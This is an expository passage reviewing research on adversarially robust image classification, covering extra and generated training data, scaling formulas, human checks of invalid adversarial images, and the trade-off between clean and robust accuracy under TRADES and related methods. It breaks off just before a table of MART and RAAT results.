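Robust overfitting is part of a wider gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with PGD until it classified essentially all attacked training images correctly. On test images, its accuracy was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy was nearly the same on training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the CIFAR-10 training set may be large enough for ordinary learning but too small for robust learning.

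### Why robust learning may need more examples

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" proves that robust classification can need more examples than standard classification, using a simple model of data with two classes. Each example has $d$ features, whose means are about 1 in size and have opposite signs in the two classes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$ is added to each feature. One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on unperturbed data. Keeping the error that low under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ requires a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

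Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 features with averages of $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The simplest classifier uses the features of one labelled example from the first class as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 features. For a new example of the first class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always correctly positive.

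An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can lower that score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, where the noise doesn't cancel. The sum is about 41,000, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,000 and flips nearly every answer. Averaging 100 labelled examples instead of using one cuts the noise in the weights from 5 to 0.5. The sum then falls to about 10,100, and the attack can only halve the score.

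No learning algorithm can avoid the need for more examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies to every algorithm and matches the number above except for a logarithmic factor. Their proof builds the attack from the training examples. When there are few of them, the best estimate of each feature's average is close to zero, because the noise is much larger than the signal. The attacker shifts each new example by that estimate, towards the other class. If the shift fits within the budget, no one can tell the two classes apart using only the training examples.

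The gap depends on the type of data. In a second model, every feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, with some values flipped at random. A classifier that first rounds each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is enough for robustness as well. MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white, resemble this second model. Adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images robust training needed but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

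Photographs are far more complicated than either model, so the theorem doesn't predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need. Schmidt and colleagues found more direct evidence in an experiment on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. As they enlarged the training set, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Unlabelled photographs

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argued that the additional images don't need labels, because robustness requires a network to give the same answer everywhere near an image, whatever that answer is. Their method, robust self-training, gets the missing labels from an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images, which is already accurate enough to supply them.

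1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5% under the paper's strongest attack, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. AutoAttack later lowered the robust figure to 59.53%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra images improve robustness only when training also uses the attack.

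SVHN's 531,000 extra training images come with labels, so the dataset can be used to test how much the labels matter. Adding these images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and using the true labels added at most one more point.

They also proved a matching result for the Gaussian model. Robust learning in that model still needs the larger number of examples, up to a constant factor, but only as many labels as ordinary learning. Irrelevant examples increase the number needed. If only half of the unlabelled examples belong to either class, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and therefore four times as many in total.

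### Generated images

By 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network reached 65.87% robust accuracy with extra photographs, while the same design reached 57.14% without them. The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its owners then withdrew over offensive content. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced them with images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An ordinary classifier labelled these images, as in robust self-training.

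Even very poor generated images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the pixels of each class and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. Training on one blur for every four real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as weight averaging or TRADES usually adds. Robustness fell once blurs made up more than half of each batch.

Gowal and colleagues explain this with an idealised argument about a network of unlimited size. Generated images are then sufficient for robust learning under three conditions:

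- The classifier that labels them is accurate on realistic images.
- The generator almost never produces an image that is adversarial to that classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing any realistic image.

Blurs can satisfy the second condition and, in principle, the third, though only with an enormous number of samples. A real network doesn't have the capacity to fit so many unrealistic images, so the generator's output should also resemble real photographs.

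The best generator they tested was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that samples from several kinds of generator helped, but only the diffusion model's samples helped much, adding 6.29 points. Training only on a million generated images gave better robustness than training only on the 50,000 real ones. With 100 million generated images and a larger network, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10%, slightly above the earlier record set with extra photographs.

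Images generated from a small dataset can make up for its size, but they can't overcome a true shortage of information. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm, including one that trains a generator first. The gain therefore suggests that earlier robust networks left much of the information in CIFAR-10 unused. The generator's design may also contribute useful assumptions about what images look like.

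Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same procedure but used a newer diffusion model, EDM. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as a standard network represents them; lower is better. EDM's FID was 1.97, compared with 3.17 for the older model. People can't see this difference in the images, but robust accuracy rose to 70.69% and clean accuracy to 93.25%.

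A mid-sized network trained on one million of the new images reached 63.35%, while the same design had needed 100 million of the older images to reach 63.38%. Besides using better images, Wang and colleagues specified the class of each image EDM generated, so the images came with labels, and they kept only the fifth of the images that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Robust overfitting disappeared in their runs.

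The table gives the history as RobustBench records it, with the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each network. The first number in a network's name is its depth and the second is its width.

| Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD training, 2017) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 500,000 unlabelled photographs (2019) | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
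| 100 million generated (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated by EDM (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Larger networks and changes in training methods contributed to the rise along with better data. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of size by training two networks with a million generated images and identical settings. Robust accuracy was 63.35% for WideResNet-28-10 and 65.54% for the much larger WideResNet-70-16.

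### A formula for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to predict how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million samples, using seven generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They then fitted a formula for the test loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{e}$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training samples and $F$ is the FID of the generated images. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs.

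The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of samples grows. The third depends on neither, so it is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Worse images raise the second and third terms, so reaching a given loss takes more samples and the lowest achievable loss is higher. With perfect images ($F = 0$), the formula reduces to $A/N^a + B/D^b + E$.

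The formula accurately predicted the loss on two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It failed on the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54, so they also tried a more complicated formula that covers all seven settings. Both formulas led to similar conclusions.

A formula of this kind shows how best to spend a fixed amount of computation. The number of arithmetic operations in training is about $7822\,ND$. (For language models the usual estimate is $6ND$. The number is much larger here because a convolutional network uses each weight at many places in the image, and because every sample takes ten attack steps.) Minimising the loss for a given number of operations $C$ gives

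$$N^* \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

With good images, the exponents are 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of samples, so a developer with 100 times as much computation should use a network about 9 times larger and about 11 times as many samples. Poor images shift the balance towards size. A separate analysis, based on the best loss at each level of computation in the training curves, gave exponents of 0.56 for size and 0.43 for samples with good images, and 0.73 and 0.27 with the worst ones.

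By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for the computation spent on it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction by training a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same computation. It reached 71.59%, almost a point higher than the record network. The formula also predicts that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more computation, which is worthwhile if the network will classify many images later.

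Their largest network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It trained on 500 million samples, including repeats. RobustBench lists 300 million synthetic images for it, and the training data contained one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. At that ratio, about 62 million of the samples would be repeats of the 50,000 real images, and each synthetic image would appear about one and a half times on average. A smaller effort that used only synthetic images still reached 71.7%.

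### The plateau near 90%

According to the formula, more computation can't take robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 much above 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Getting there would also take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. Their record network needed a little over $10^{21}$, about a billionth as many.

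Both figures are extrapolations. The method did not force the fitted floor $E$ above zero, but its value depends on extending curves nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs. The runs also cover only one dataset and one family of networks, and a more efficient design could change the compute required.

To find out whether the plateau is real, Bartoldson and colleagues examined all 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, including those it misclassified without any attack. Three people labelled the attacked versions and rated their own confidence as high or low, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

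The people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. If they had also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the rest, no object was clearly visible. Invalid images aren't true adversarial examples, because their correct label has changed. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

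All three people belonged to the research team, so they had an interest in the answer and knew what the images were. Three people are also too few to give a reliable estimate of human accuracy. The attack can't have caused all of their errors. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean ones. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the ones the network gets wrong probably include many of the hardest.

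The match between the human score of 90.46% and the predicted plateau is weaker support than it looks, because the human score depends on which network the attack targeted. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. If so, attacks on a still more robust network could yield more invalid images and a different human score.

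### What networks accept as a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer another explanation for the remaining errors. They measured how many dimensions there are in the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold.

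To draw samples from it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the class until it passed 90%. They then measured how the samples vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th independent direction, the participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 2 if the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

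The images that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network confidently classifies as cats had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so they vary in almost every possible direction. Nearly all of them look like noise to a person. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a participation ratio of about 10. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for real images.

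If such a set spreads in almost every direction, most images should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues quantified this for a toy case in which the set is an ellipsoid. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. The total falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

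The theory predicts that more robust networks have sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, most of them from RobustBench. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, still more than twenty times that of real images. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, every class had a ratio above 1,300 and the samples looked like noise. In one with 71.07%, recognisable animals appeared in three classes (horse, dog and deer), which had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

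This is a correlation, and adversarial training could produce robustness and low dimension separately. The fixed threshold of 90% is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly. The toy calculation doesn't match the scale of actual attacks either, since changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of about 3, far less than 50. The calculation explains the direction of the effect but doesn't show that such a small budget is enough to fool a network.

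The two explanations are mostly compatible because they concern different errors. Of 10,000 test images, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network failed on 727 that their human raters could not reliably recognise either, and on 1,902 that at least some raters could. Only the second group shows the network falling short of human vision, which is the failure Salvatore and colleagues try to explain. They assume that attacks that fool networks don't fool people, but this is no longer always true for the most robust networks.

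Their own samples suggest why, since raising the "horse" score of an ordinary network adds noise to the image, while doing the same with a highly robust network can draw something like a horse. An attack on the robust network is then more likely to make a person see a horse too. If that is right, invalid images should make up a growing share of the errors as networks improve, but neither study has tested this.

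### Using the generator's internal signals

A diffusion model also computes many intermediate signals while it removes noise, and these contain useful information about what an image shows. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used them as a second training target. For each training image, they run a frozen diffusion model on a slightly noisy copy and record its internal representation. The classifier sees the attacked image, and a small additional network translates its own internal representation into a comparable form. The training loss then includes a reward for similarity between the two:

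$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adversarial}} - \lambda\,\cos(\text{classifier's representation},\ \text{diffusion model's representation})$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1.2. The diffusion model and the additional network are needed only during training, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy, without and with the target | AutoAttack, without and with the target |
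|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62%, 89.18% | 55.27%, 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12%, 92.32% | 63.35%, 64.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44%, 93.17% | 67.31%, 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35%, 95.13% | 71.31%, 72.03% |

Robustness improved most when training used no synthetic images, which suggests that the images and the internal signals supply some of the same information. The benefit seems to come from learning to generate images. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a classifier of similar design trained on noisy images, robust accuracy with a million synthetic images fell to 62.62%, below the original recipe's 63.35%.

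They also doubt that image quality is the main reason synthetic data works. Synthetic images tend to be easier to classify than real ones, and networks trained on them concentrate the information they use into fewer internal directions. That would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that leaving out the hardest real images improves robustness. But quality matters too. Five of Bartoldson and colleagues' seven generator settings used the same diffusion model and differed only in the number of noise-removal steps, and those with better FIDs led to lower losses.

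### The highest figures so far

ViT-B/2 in the table above is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Transformers had done poorly at robust classification of small datasets, apparently because they overfit without a lot of data. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained them on 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had generated. Under AutoAttack, the largest transformer reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10, with 95.76% clean accuracy, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is higher than that of the top entry on RobustBench, which didn't list the network as of April 2026.

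Size and training time both contributed. Each epoch covered 50,000 images, most of them synthetic.

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last run used 500 million samples, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' record run, but with a sixth as many different synthetic images. In shorter runs, Wu and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 56.85% with only real images, 73.77% with 90% synthetic images and 73.56% with only synthetic images.

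ImageNet results use a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The highest ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.0%, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). The network has a billion weights and trained on a billion images, about a thousand times as many as ImageNet contains. To limit computation, most of the training used a lightweight version of adversarial training, and a shorter, more intensive stage followed.

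*VanillaBench* reports that 29 of 30 robust networks on the ImageNet leaderboard used no additional training data. One of the stronger conventional networks, a ConvNeXt-L with about 198 million weights, reaches 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.8% on clean images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

Synthetic images also help on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a smaller ConvNeXt-B that already had strong general-purpose training. Its robust accuracy was 49.40% with ImageNet alone, 54.34% with 4 million generated images added, and 56.42% when they also added the diffusion model's internal signals. Larger networks also tend to be more robust on ImageNet, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The billion-weight network is larger than the ConvNeXt-L and also had far more data,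 so the 11-point difference between them doesn't show how much size and data each contributed.

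## The loss of clean accuracy on images

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying unaltered images. In 2017, it lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 percentage points. Synthetic training data has since reduced the loss but not eliminated it. Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes from the images themselves, from having too few of them, or from the training methods.

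### How large the loss is

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate a comparable network is after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 robust networks listed on RobustBench. The table gives the mean gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust networks and four ordinarily trained references.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Best ordinary network | Median ordinary network | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
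|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which conflict with some of its captions. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy below 64%, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%.

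The gap in clean accuracy on ImageNet between adversarially trained and ordinary networks changes by a factor of two depending on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The best ordinary networks often have newer designs, and some were trained on very large outside collections of photographs, so the gap to them includes much more than the effect of adversarial training. Comparing networks of the same architecture comes closer to isolating that effect.

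*VanillaBench* could match 184 networks by architecture, but 94 of these matches are approximate. Those 94 networks have architectures with no published accuracy under ordinary training, so it used related architectures instead. For WideResNet-70-16, which is common among robust networks, it used the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A larger ordinary network would probably be slightly more accurate, so this substitution probably makes the CIFAR-10 gap look too small.

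For CIFAR-100, the paper seems to have used the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, as the reference. It lists a WideResNet-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 75.13% as 20.21 points below its reference, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That matches the substitute's CIFAR-10 accuracy, whereas the paper reports only 80.75% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. The mean gap of 17.47 points is therefore probably too high. The 13.96-point gap for exact matches avoids this problem but covers only ten networks.

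Robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture can still differ in their training data. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks under the $\ell_\infty$ limit used additional data, which would have helped an ordinary network too. The averages also mix old and new methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under that limit have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, about six points above the average for all 98.

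In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured the loss more cleanly with a controlled experiment. They trained one residual network design on CIFAR-10 with several $\ell_\infty$ budgets, first on adversarial examples alone, then on batches that were half clean. They measured robust accuracy at the budget used in training.

| Budget | Clean, all adversarial | Robust, all adversarial | Clean, half and half | Robust, half and half |
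|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

The loss of clean accuracy roughly doubles each time the budget doubles, from 2.6 to 5.7 to 12.6 points. Mixing clean images into training recovers some of the loss, but at a budget of 8/255 it lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points while raising clean accuracy by 5.2 points. The loss is small on MNIST, where clean accuracy was 99.31% after ordinary training, 99.36% after adversarial training with a budget of 0.1, and 97.37% with a budget of 0.3.

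### A task in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. Their example has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each equal to the label times a small number $\eta$, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

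Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.02. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all of them cuts the noise from 1 to 0.01, so the average lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero and has the correct sign 97.7% of the time. (The paper's own example uses a slightly larger $\eta$, equivalent to 0.03 here, which raises this above 99%.)

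An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to $-0.02$ for the class $+1$, and from $-0.02$ to 0.02 for the class $-1$. The average then has the correct sign only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.04 can't reverse its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
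| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Most accurate combination of both | 99.2% | 9.8% |

The same trade-off applies to every other classifier. When the attack alters an input from class $+1$ whose strong feature is correct, the input's weak features follow the same distribution as those of class $-1$, so it looks just like an unaltered input from class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier has to treat the two alike, though their correct labels differ. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the unaltered data, and inputs with a correct one make up 95% of the attacked data. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the highest possible robust accuracy by 19 points. At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%, and at 99% it can be at most 19%.

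Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

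This supports the mechanism in one simple task but doesn't show that the useful features of photographs divide in the same way. People seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, a network that has to give up those features would lose accuracy, even though people can do the task without them.

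### Distances between image classes

Some loss of clean accuracy would be inevitable if images of different classes were closer together than an attacker can move them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances and found that they are much larger than the attack budget. In CIFAR-10, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between two training images with different labels is 0.212, or about 54/255, compared with a budget of 8/255. MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet also have wide separations, as does SVHN, the house-number dataset, once three duplicate or very noisy images are left out.

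Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least twice the attack budget apart. The classifier picks the class with the member nearest to the image. An attacked CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its original and still at least 0.181 from every image of another class, so no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer.

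The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image each class can contain. If it can measure distances only to training images, the same rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the guarantee doesn't extend to new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the full range of images those datasets sample.

That limitation matters because data from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test. Yang and colleagues point out that the task's classes aren't separated, since Gaussian noise can in principle bring two inputs arbitrarily close together. But in a sample of realistic size, with 10,000 noisy features, any two inputs would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, far more than the perturbation budget of 0.04. A dataset can therefore have widely separated classes even when no classifier can be both accurate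 and robust on new data.

Their training experiments are more informative about where the loss arises. As in the work of Schmidt and colleagues, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was far more accurate on attacked training images (about 93%) than on attacked test images (43.51%). Its clean accuracy was 99.84% on training images and 83.51% on test images, so it was both accurate and robust on the training images.

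Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals during training and often improves results on new data. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinarily trained network with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy, so dropout removed roughly half of the loss. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy only from 85.55% to 86.43%, still more than seven points below ordinary training. Better generalisation can evidently improve both kinds of accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 dropout doesn't improve generalisation nearly enough to recover the lost clean accuracy.

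### Too few training examples

Another objection to the task of Tsipras and colleagues is that its attack destroys the evidence for the correct label. After the attack shifts the weak features, even an ideal observer would usually choose the wrong class. The same objection applies to an example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). In that example, the correct label alternates between strips exactly as wide as the attack budget, so the attacker can always move an input into a strip where the other label is correct.

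In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that small changes to a photograph don't change its correct label, because a person still sees the same object. They show that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when every altered input keeps its correct label and a perfect solution exists. In their example, the cause is a shortage of data.

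In the example, a learner predicts a number from three features. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$ and the only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, with the correct answer 1. Many rules fit this input, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, $y = x_3$. This rule ignores $x_1$, so if $x_1^2$ averages 1, its mean squared error on new inputs is 1.

Now add the altered input $(1, 1, 0)$, whose correct answer is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs give

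$$y = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3$$

The error in the weight on $x_1$ has halved, but the rule now uses $x_2$, which is irrelevant. If $x_2^2$ averages 9, the mean squared error rises to $0.25\times 1 + 0.25\times 9 = 2.5$. The new input was labelled correctly, but it was not enough to determine which of the two features mattered. Further inputs that separated $x_1$ from $x_2$ would remove the error.

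If this explanation is right, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that pattern on CIFAR-10, but Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few images, mainly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. The two results may come from different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, in some simple models with a small perturbation budget, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then disappears. The 50,000 labelled training images in CIFAR-10 are not enough to tell whether the loss there would reach zero with more data.

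Raghunathan and colleagues also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra photographs. They proved that in linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never does worse on clean inputs than the ordinary solution it starts from. On CIFAR-10, the benefit is smaller but real. Robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training data | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust |
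|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| With 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 96.4% | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. This supports the data explanation better than a rise in the robust network's accuracy alone would, because the ordinary network was also trained on the extra photographs. But the self-training loss can also include unaltered images, which raise clean accuracy by themselves, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

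Of the three explanations, a shortage of data has the most direct support from experiments on photographs. These experiments don't rule out a smaller loss of accuracy that would remain however much data was added.

### TRADES and the price of robustness

Whatever causes the loss, a developer has to decide how much of it to accept. TRADES makes that choice explicit. An attacked image can end up misclassified in two ways: the network was already wrong about it, or the network was right and the attack changed its answer. Zhang and colleagues call the share of images in the latter group the boundary error, so

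$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

If a network misclassifies 13 of 100 unaltered images and an attack flips another 40, its robust error is 53%.

Gradient descent can't minimise these counts directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves a count unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each count with a smooth upper bound. For two classes, suppose the network gives an image $x$ a score $f(x)$ and chooses the class by the score's sign. An attack that changes $x$ to $x'$ flips the answer if $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. A decreasing loss function that is at least 1 at zero is at least 1 for any negative product. Its largest value over the allowed changes is therefore never smaller than the boundary count, which is 1 if an attack can flip the answer and 0 otherwise.

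They proved that no bound of this kind can be tighter without assumptions about the data or the network. For more than two classes, they use cross-entropy for both parts, an extension that the proof doesn't cover:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[L\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \beta\,\max_{x'} L\bigl(f(x), f(x')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The second term penalizes differences between the model's outputs on the clean and altered images, and $\beta$ sets its weight. (In the paper's notation, $\beta$ is $1/\lambda$.) PGD searches for the altered image with the largest difference. It starts from a slightly noisy copy of the original image because the difference is smallest at the original, so the gradient there is zero.

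Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As $\beta$ rises, each additional point of accuracy under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0.

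The best value of $\beta$ depends on how often attacks occur. If all mistakes are equally harmful, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the total number of mistakes only when attackers alter more than about 19% of inputs. Raising it from 1 to 5 reduces the total only when they alter more than about 47%. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary road signs, so a designer might prefer an ordinary network. A higher $\beta$ can still make sense if mistakes caused by an attacker do much more harm than ordinary ones.

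### MART and robust alignment

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) uses a penalty like that of TRADES but weights it more heavily on images where the network gives the correct label a low probability. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained MART, TRADES and plain PGD training under the same conditions, alongside a new method called RAAT. These are their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs.

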